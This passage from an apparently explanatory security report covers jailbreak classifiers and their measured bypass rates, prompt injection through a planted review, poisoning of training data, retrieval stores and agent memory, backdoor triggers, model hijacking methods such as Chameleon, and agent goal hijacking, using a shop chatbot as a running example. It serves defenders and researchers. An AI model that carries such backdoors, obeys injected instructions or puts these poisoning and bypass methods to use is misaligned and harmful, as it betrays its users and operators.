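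A later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution covering chemical weapons. By Anthropic's figures, it cut the jailbreak success rate in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic and increased inference compute by 23.7%. Anthropic has since reported that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the contest. Refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because contestants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden answer.

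### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a flaw in checking the two halves of a conversation separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking pieces of text, or have the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. Such disguises have a drawback for the attacker because they make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

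Their answer was an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they put cheaper checks in front of it. The final design starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the model computes anyway while writing its reply. In one worked example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

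final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table gives the results for each stage. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
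| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a rebuilt version with its own settings, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% from 2025. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% more compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.

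The savings in compute are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. None of them found a universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

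### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI companies' safeguards. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The announcement does not specify which generation of Constitutional Classifiers the institute attacked.

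The attack cost only about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's, but it needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. AISI ran the GPT-5 attack on accounts that were exempt from enforcement, and says an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classification of single conversations may not be enough. This is the strongest argument for account enforcement, because an attacker can learn from each blocked attempt until a ban ends the series. OpenAI also applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

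The provider identifies the account by the shop's API key, so one persistent jailbreaker could get the shop itself flagged unless the shop distinguishes between its visitors.

In July the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also shows that skill matters a lot, since the number of universal jailbreaks rose from 63 to 385 for Grok and from 18 to 231 for Gemini when experts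 steered the search by hand.

Experts may still be able to break a model that gets a clean result in that test. FAR.AI used common techniques, held some attacks back, and describes its standard as a minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the card discloses that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks.

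Fable 5 has a longer record of resistance, though much of it comes from tests that Anthropic arranged. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrower ones, which worked on particular, simpler tasks. The industry trend is similar. For certain kinds of request, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

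### Why these defences miss the planted review

A safety classifier checks content for forbidden subjects, and the review's instruction contains none. The resulting email looks like an ordinary order confirmation. Judging the prompt and the reply together does not help much either, because the context contains a request to send the order and the assistant sends it. To recognise the attack, a classifier would have to identify the request as coming from a reviewer rather than the customer.

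Anthropic could add a category to the constitution, since the method is meant to adapt to new threats, but a rule against emailing order details to unfamiliar addresses would block the confirmation for every new customer. The harm depends on who wrote the instruction and who owns the address, which cannot be determined from the text alone. Refusal training has the same limitation. Account enforcement is even less effective, because the reviewer has no account with the model's provider and the suspicious traffic comes from the shop during an innocent customer's chat.

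Defenses against jailbreaks can sometimes stop an injection too. If the review told the assistant to write malware, a safety classifier might block the reply, whoever had given the order. Injection filters have the different task of looking for instructions in retrieved text, and Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers often get past them.

### The case for a single name

Many security professionals nevertheless classify jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security, a security vendor, notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue both do so, and sees some logic in it because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. OWASP's August 2026 revision seems to keep this broad usage. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes prompt injection as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour, with harmful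 content among the possible results. Microsoft, in its alerts for AI services, describes a jailbreak as "carried out using a direct prompt injection technique" and says it may give the attacker access to sensitive data or privileged functions.

The shop's case gives this usage some support. The visitor's role-play enters the same context window as the system prompt, which tells the assistant to discuss only the shop's products, so to get his malware he must get past the shop's rule as well as the provider's. Willison's test excludes attacks on a bare model, but almost every commercial chatbot joins a user's text to a developer's prompt. An analyst reading the log sees someone typing text to override instructions, and it may not matter much whose instructions they were.

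The distinction matters when the analyst has to choose a remedy. Microsoft's alerts combine the two problems, but its severity guide separates them because a leak of another user's data and a harmful paragraph need different responses. Pillar Security complains that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without saying whether it covers jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection. A shop that bought a jailbreak filter under that label could block every request for malware and still email its customers' orders to the reviewer.

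## How does poisoned data change what a model does?

A jailbreak filter would also miss the altered manual in the shop's knowledge base, and an injection filter probably would too, because the page contains no instructions for the assistant. The fraudster altered the manual before the customer opened the chat, so nobody in the conversation does anything unusual when the assistant gives her the fraudster's support number.

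An attacker can poison data at five points. Three are stages of training, which change the model's parameters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour a developer wants, and feedback training adjusts it again according to people's ratings of its answers. The other two points, a retrieval store and an agent's long-term memory, hold text outside the model. Long-term memory consists of notes that the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones.

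| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A way to publish text that the developer's crawler will collect | Potentially the life of the model and of others built on it | Remove the documents and train again; more training on clean data may only weaken it |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to add or change examples, such as work as a contractor or chats that the shop later trains on | Until the developer replaces the fine-tuned model | Return to the model from before fine-tuning, clean the examples and repeat |
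| Feedback data | A job rating answers, or a rating button open to the public | Until the developer replaces the model | Discard the suspect ratings and repeat the feedback training |
| Retrieval store | Permission to edit it, or control of a source it copies from | Until someone corrects the text | Restore the earlier page and rebuild the search index |
| Long-term memory | A web page, email or file that the agent will read | Until someone deletes the entry | Delete the entry and any later notes based on it |

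### Backdoors and triggers

The altered manual misleads everyone who asks about the machine it covers, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts its training text better. If a certain phrase always precedes a certain behaviour in the poisoned examples and rarely occurs elsewhere, it reliably predicts that behaviour, and the model learns to produce the behaviour when the phrase appears. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so a tester who does not know the phrase sees nothing wrong.

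The attacker can choose a trigger string that never occurs in normal text, but must then get it into the trained model's input, for example by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also tested an ordinary trigger, a folder path containing a particular company's name. That company's employees would supply the trigger themselves through their normal work.

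### The 250-document study

Until recently, most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, which made 72 models.

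The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger was only meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure in a model that has not been fine-tuned. The team gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how improbable the tokens are. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work reliably on any model with 100.

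The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need under different assumptions.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed at 0.1% of the text, as in earlier work | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
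| Documents needed at 0.0035% of the text | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents that sufficed in the experiment | 250 | 250 |

Because the attacker needs a fixed count of 250 documents rather than a percentage of the training data, a larger collection makes the attack easier by offering more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The fixed count applies to targeted backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that general damage to a model's quality grows with the poisoned share of the data.

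The study did not show that the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters or pretraining attacks that cause more harmful behaviour. They also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic considers this step the attacker's main difficulty, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

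### Getting in, and surviving later training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a training set (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). They simulated the posting on saved copies of pages to avoid polluting the real web. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to select good text. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

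Genuine comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the planted ones, so the filters were not detecting malice. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, so the behaviour in the 250-document study may be one of the easier kinds to remove.

Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous backdoor, in which a trigger was meant to make an agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the company's folder path.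 On a single try, the rate was about 51%. With the rare string as the trigger, the 32-try rate was only 10.5%.

With 250 documents, all five test runs had a success rate of zero, so the figure from the 2025 study should not be quoted as the number of documents needed to take over an agent. However, these were single runs of small models, and they don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters for complex behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, which is too erratic to support either view.

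The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a rival, and larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning, with under 15% of the effect remaining at 709 million parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples weaken a general preference but do not affect a rule about a trigger they do not contain.

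### Fine-tuning and feedback

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack that makes a model leak its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim leaks stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the dataset grew fourfold.

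In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning that affects one type of task, attacks using ten poisoned examples (1% of the training set) succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. The planted behaviour spread to other tasks in under 0.5% of cases. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a company that checked its new model by running those benchmarks would not detect the poisoning.

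Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

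The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned set, so nothing in that set shows which of them goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or German, which makes the name the better predictor. The transfer through number lists depends on the two copies starting from the same model, but the strengthening effect of clean data does not. In an experiment with obsolete bird names taken from a book, clean examples raised the rate at which a model adopted a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. However, mixing in clean data can weaken the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). Auditing one batch of data at a time can still miss a backdoor, because a batch can look harmless in a trial and create a backdoor once a developer combines it with the rest.

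Attackers can also change a model's parameters through feedback data. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. An attacker among the raters can consistently prefer bad answers whenever a trigger appears. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr that used poisoned ratings to create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. If the shop trained its assistant on customers' thumbs-up clicks, a group of fake customers could try something similar. Training on clean feedback afterward does not reliably remove a backdoor, since a round of feedback training on clean safety data lowered the success rate of Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

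### The knowledge base

Poisoning a retrieval store requires no training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store. Each text must resemble the question closely enough for the search step to select it, and must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the context window. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each requirement and joined them.

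An attacker planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and models gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on a set of common search questions. The attacker could not see the store, query the model or inspect the search software. Five texts can be enough because the search step passes only a handful of passages to the model. If it returns five, five well-aimed texts can fill every place. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needed only one text per question.

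Zou and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so the 97% figure describes older models. Newer models may be better at noticing when sources conflict, but that would not help the shop, which has only one manual for each machine. The fraudster's version replaced the true number, so the document store has no other source to contradict it.

### A false fact or an instruction

The model retrieves both the altered manual and the malicious review, but only the review is an indirect prompt injection, because it contains an instruction while the manual just contains a wrong number. A simple test is to imagine a new employee reading the two pages. The employee would find an instruction in a review odd and ignore it, but would give customers the fraudster's number in good faith.

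The test also shows which defences can help. A model that never followed instructions in retrieved text would be safe from the review, but it would still repeat the number because it is meant to answer from the manual. Removing the email tool would not help either, because the customer calls the number herself.

A false statement can work like an instruction when an agent acts on what it reads. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the shop's returns policy saying that staff confirm each refund by sending the order details to a certain address. The sentence is worded as a fact, but an agent with an email tool may treat it as a procedure to follow. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how well injection filters detect both explicit and disguised attacks. PromptArmor, the large-model filter that stopped every attack in its own AgentDojo test, detected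 84% of the texts with explicit signs of an attack but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records.

### Long-term memory

Dash and colleagues studied attacks on agents' memory, where a planted text can have effects long after the session in which the agent read it. An agent might read a web page, save a false note about its user's preferences, and act on it weeks later, when the page is gone. The attacker needs no direct access to the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes other routes, including planting malicious records just by chatting with the agent.

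A memory attack works only if the agent saves the malicious note, retrieves it later and acts on it. Published success rates often cover only one of these stages. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same model. OpenClaw saved the malicious note in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the saved notes, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

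Much of the gap comes from the agents' design. Hermes saves notes more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Hermes's approach helps it remember its user but also makes it easier to poison. Hermes can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure that it refines with each use, so a malicious step may become part of a routine that appears to work well.

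*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the spring of 2026, using documents that made an assistant store a false memory about its user. When a later conversation was on a related subject, the full attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests that targeted what the assistant said, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of tests that targeted an agent's actions. On unrelated subjects, the rates were at most 1% and 5%, respectively. A false memory about coffee machines would therefore have little effect until the user came back to buy one.

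The best instructions against saving memories from outside documents reduced successful writes to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but were less dependable with other models. On Kimi K2.6, an attack adapted to the defence raised the write rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

### Finding the poison and removing it

A filter on user prompts doesn't check the data that the attacker has poisoned. The customer's question about her coffee machine is genuine, and the false number is in the data store. A backdoor's trigger may be in the prompt, where the filter can check it, but the trigger can be a first name or a folder path, which the filter couldn't block without also blocking ordinary work.

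The shop's cheapest protection is to control who can write to the data store. It could let two employees edit manuals, require a second person to approve any change to contact details, and keep customer reviews in a separate collection that the assistant never uses for policies or telephone numbers. The same principle applies to an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what it may save, and OpenClaw's lower rates suggest that being selective about what is saved helps.

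Provenance records show where each item came from, who changed it and when. The search step can use them to rank the manufacturer's manual above an anonymous upload, and after an incident the shop can use them to find everything else from the same source. But an accurate record of the source does not guarantee a correct memory. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a social media post truthfully states the preferences of the person it was written for, and the victim's agent saves them as the victim's own. Existing provenance checks miss the mistake because the post is true and its author is correctly identified.

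Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. That advantage depends on the defender being able to detect the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the malicious rule in ordinary technical prose. A filter could more easily spot the ones that acted out the rule in sample conversations, but those mostly failed. When a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them.

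Testing the finished model is difficult because the tester has to guess the trigger or the affected task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audited 108 models that had been fine-tuned on poisoned data. When the affected task was specified, the method detected 61 to 64 of them, depending on the run. When it had to find the task itself, it correctly identified 53 to 56 and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The method is useful for screening, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is unpoisoned, especially if the attack was small. Even with the task specified, it caught only about a third of the models with ten poisoned examples.

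Rollback works if someone has kept a clean version and knows when the tampering began. The shop can restore last month's manual in minutes, and it can also return to the model it used before fine-tuning. If the provider's pretraining was poisoned, the shop cannot repair it and would have to switch models or limit what the assistant can do. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before they run, because a backdoor has to produce the harmful command whatever its trigger was.

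The equivalent check for the telephone number takes a few lines of ordinary code. The shop keeps a list of its real support numbers outside the knowledge base, and its program blocks any answer containing a telephone number that is not on the list. This would stop the fraudster's number even if nobody had found the altered page, but it would not catch a wrong voltage.

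## What does "model hijacking" mean?

Researchers introduced model hijacking as an attack that poisons a model's training data so that the model also performs a task its owner doesn't know about. Security teams also use the term for redirecting an agent to an attacker's task, replacing or altering the model itself, and using a model that someone else pays for. Each attack lets an outsider use the model for their own purposes, but the attacks require different kinds of access, so the defences differ.

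| Use of the term | How it works | Access the attacker needs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task hijacking | Poisoned training data teaches the model a hidden second task | A way to add training examples, and later to query the model | Control over who supplies the training data |
| Agent goal hijacking | Text that an agent reads replaces the user's task with the attacker's | A review, web page, email or file that the agent will read | Limits on what the agent can do after reading untrusted text |
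| Model tampering | The owner unknowingly runs an altered model or sends requests to the attacker's server | A way to publish a model file, take over an old repository name or change the application's settings | Fixed versions, checksums and protected settings |
| Access takeover | An outsider runs his own work on an account or chatbot that someone else pays for | A stolen key, or only an open chatbot | Protected keys and limits on use |

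### How Chameleon hides a second task

*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) describes the Chameleon attack on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker disguises his own pictures before adding them, with their labels, to the owner's training data, because anyone who looked through the data would notice undisguised ones.

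In the main experiment, the owner wants a model that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The attacker wants the same model to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard dataset.

1. The attacker pairs the labels of the two tasks in an arbitrary order. "Airplane" stands for 0, "automobile" for 1, and so on.
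2. He trains a separate network, the Camouflager, which takes a photograph and a digit and outputs a single blended image. Training minimises

   ‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

   where x_c is the blend, x_o the photograph, x_h the digit, and F the features that an off-the-shelf image model extracts from a picture. The first term makes the blend look like the photograph. The second makes its features resemble the digit's.
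3. He blends 40,000 digits and adds the results to the owner's training data, giving each one the label paired with its digit.
4. The owner trains the classifier as usual.
5. To read a new digit, the attacker blends it with a photograph, submits it and translates the answer. If the model outputs "automobile", the digit is a 1.

The hijacked model classified 99% of the hidden digits correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.2%, 0.5% below a clean model's. It did no better than chance on digits that had not gone through the Camouflager, so an owner who tested it on handwriting would find nothing odd.

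The disguise works less well when the two sets of pictures are similarly complex. Chameleon's success rate fell to 65.7% when the hidden task was to sort celebrity faces into eight groups by make-up, smile and open mouth. A second version, Adverse Chameleon, also pushes the blend's features away from the photograph's by subtracting ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖ from the sum above. It reached 73.7%, with a loss of 3.8% on the original task.

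These attacks need a lot of poisoned data. The 40,000 blended images made up about 44% of the training set. For digits, 10,000 images (17%) worked just as well, but with only 20,000 faces the success rate dropped from 73.7% to 63.2%. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor, presumably because linking one trigger to one response is much easier to learn than a whole task. An attacker can supply a sixth of the training images only if the model's owner accepts a lot of data from a source the attacker controls.

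The owner has few good defenses once the model is trained. Salem and colleagues tried cleaning every image with a denoising network before classification. This reduced accuracy on the hidden task almost to chance, but it also lowered accuracy on the model's intended task by around 40%. Rejecting answers with unusual uncertainty didn't work either, because blends and genuine photographs produced similar levels. Inspecting the data before training is more promising because the blends have visible flaws, which Salem and colleagues list as a limitation of the attack.

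### Other models, other routes

*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to models that generate text. The attack hides a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, in a translation model. The attacker divides common words, such as the German words for "and" and "the", into two sets, one for each answer, and poisons the training data with translations that favour the matching set. The attacker later submits an ordinary English sentence and checks which set appears more often in the German translation. This gave the right answer for 84.63% of positive and negative sentences and 93.30% of news topics, without hurting the translations. The input contains no trigger, so a prompt filter has nothing to detect.

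The hidden task can use a different kind of data from the model's original task. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) encoded news articles as natural-looking images and got photo classifiers to sort them by subject with 94% to 95% accuracy.

In all these attacks, the owner trains the model. In *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains it, either as a contractor or as someone who publishes a free model on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker trains the model together with an extra layer that converts its output scores into answers to the hidden task, then releases the model without that layer. The released model kept about 98% of a clean model's performance on its advertised task. With the layer, it reached over 85% of a clean model's performance on the hidden task for most datasets. The method also works when the hidden task has more labels than the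 original one, which Chameleon cannot easily handle.

### Repurposing a model without changing it

An attacker may not need to interfere with a model's training. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) describes an attack that changed only the input to networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack placed a small picture of squares in the middle of a large patterned frame. An optimisation process adjusted the frame until the network's labels corresponded to the number of squares, so that "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. The same frame worked for every picture.

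Six networks counted the squares with at least 97.6% accuracy. With other frames, they classified MNIST digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, but CIFAR-10 photographs with only 59% to 69%. Training one of the networks to resist ordinary adversarial images hardly helped. Unlike Chameleon's attacker, this attacker needs access to the network's parameters to compute the frame. Salem and colleagues also point out that an owner who discovers the shared frame can block every input that contains it.

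Later work has blurred this contrast. One setting Salem and colleagues gave for their attack was federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server combines the changes. But when Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the poisoning methods there, in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, the success rate was only around 10%, which is chance for ten digits. A malicious participant contributes to few training rounds, and the honest participants' updates tend to erase the hidden task. Their own method succeeded 92.75% of the time with digits hidden in a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker submits honest updates and uses his copy of the model to work out small changes to his pictures that make the shared model classify them as he wants. Li, Wu and colleagues call this model hijacking, although, like reprogramming, it does not alter the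 model's training.

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, went further and used unmodified pictures. They took models trained to recognise emotions, compared the output scores or internal features for a new face with those for known faces, and took the closest match as the person's identity. On a set of 40 people, two of the four models ranked the right person first more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They suspect that large models learn more than their task requires, so they propose compressing the model or training it to unlearn a specified unwanted task, though unlearning requires the developer to guess what the attacker will want.

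The attacker can also be the system's owner. For example, a company could install cameras with a reputable vendor's emotion-recognition model, show an inspector that the model is unaltered, and use it to track members of a minority.

### Blame and parasitic computing

Salem and colleagues name two harms to the owner of a hijacked model. The owner may be blamed for the hidden task, for example if a harmless public image classifier turns out to identify faces in pornographic films. The owner also pays to run the model while the attacker uses it for free, which Salem and colleagues call parasitic computing. The term predates model hijacking, and Elsayed and colleagues trace it to work from 2001 that exploited network protocols to make other people's computers solve problems for strangers.

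Parasitic computing is a weak motive for hijacking a small image classifier. Salem and colleagues put the cost of hosting a model with Google in Europe at between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour, or from less than $1,000 to about $21,000 a year. To save that, the attacker has to train a Camouflager and corrupt a large share of someone else's data. Zhang, Salem and colleagues think the main threat is that the model's owner will be blamed for the hidden task. An accuser would have some explaining to do, though, because the hidden task in Chameleon works only with the attacker's own Camouflager.

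Large language models are easier to hijack, because they can already do thousands of tasks and the attacker only has to ask. Wright's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, developers noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, Pepper, could answer complex coding questions. One of them connected Pepper to a popular programming tool and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. InternetUA's *Спеціально для програмістів. Розробник перетворив чат-бота Chipotle на безкоштовного ШІ-помічника* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Wright's article, reports that the project collected more than 800 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub before Chipotle changed its service to prevent such use.

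This is hijacking in the everyday sense of taking over paid access, and it requires no stolen password. Lawyers Wright interviewed doubted that it broke the US law against computer fraud, since Chipotle had opened the bot to everyone for free. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. That argument does not apply to LLMjacking, which relies on stolen keys or credentials.

A shop can limit free use of its chatbot by capping the length of each answer, an option listed in *This problem might not need a solution* (2026). The answer about the coffee machine took 150 tokens, so a cap of a few hundred would rarely affect customers but would make the assistant much less useful for writing programs. A visitor could still ask for a program in pieces. The same article suggests that a company might do best to ignore such users and concentrate on its customers, which is reasonable as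 long as there are few of them. A cap on the chatbot's answers doesn't protect against a stolen key, because the thief calls the model directly.

### Agents with a new goal

A different kind of hijacking occurs when a delivery note makes the shop's assistant drop the customer's question and send phishing emails. OWASP (2025) published a separate top ten for agentic applications that December, and its first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path.

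NIST ties the term more closely to the route of attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines agent hijacking as "a type of indirect prompt injection". The centre's later post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats the two terms as synonyms.

In its AgentDojo tests, however, the centre counts a hijacking whenever the agent completes the attacker's task. When it tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. In another test, with five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, so the centre recommends looking at the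 rate for each task as well as the average.

Newer models still have this problem. In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and each model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xu and Chen, 2026) also reports over 70 vendor-confirmed flaws in commercial products.

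An injection does not always hijack the agent's goal. If an injection in a review makes the shop's assistant state the wrong voltage, the assistant is still working on the customer's question. A false note in an agent's memory or a backdoor in its model can also redirect the agent without any injected text in the current session. OWASP's agentic list, as presented in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, has separate entries for memory poisoning and supply-chain weaknesses.

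Defences depend less on how the attacker took control. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and zero-trust design, in which each part of a system checks requests even from other parts. Allowing the shop's email tool to send only to the address on the order would also stop the phishing messages, however the attacker redirected the assistant.

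### A different model under the same name

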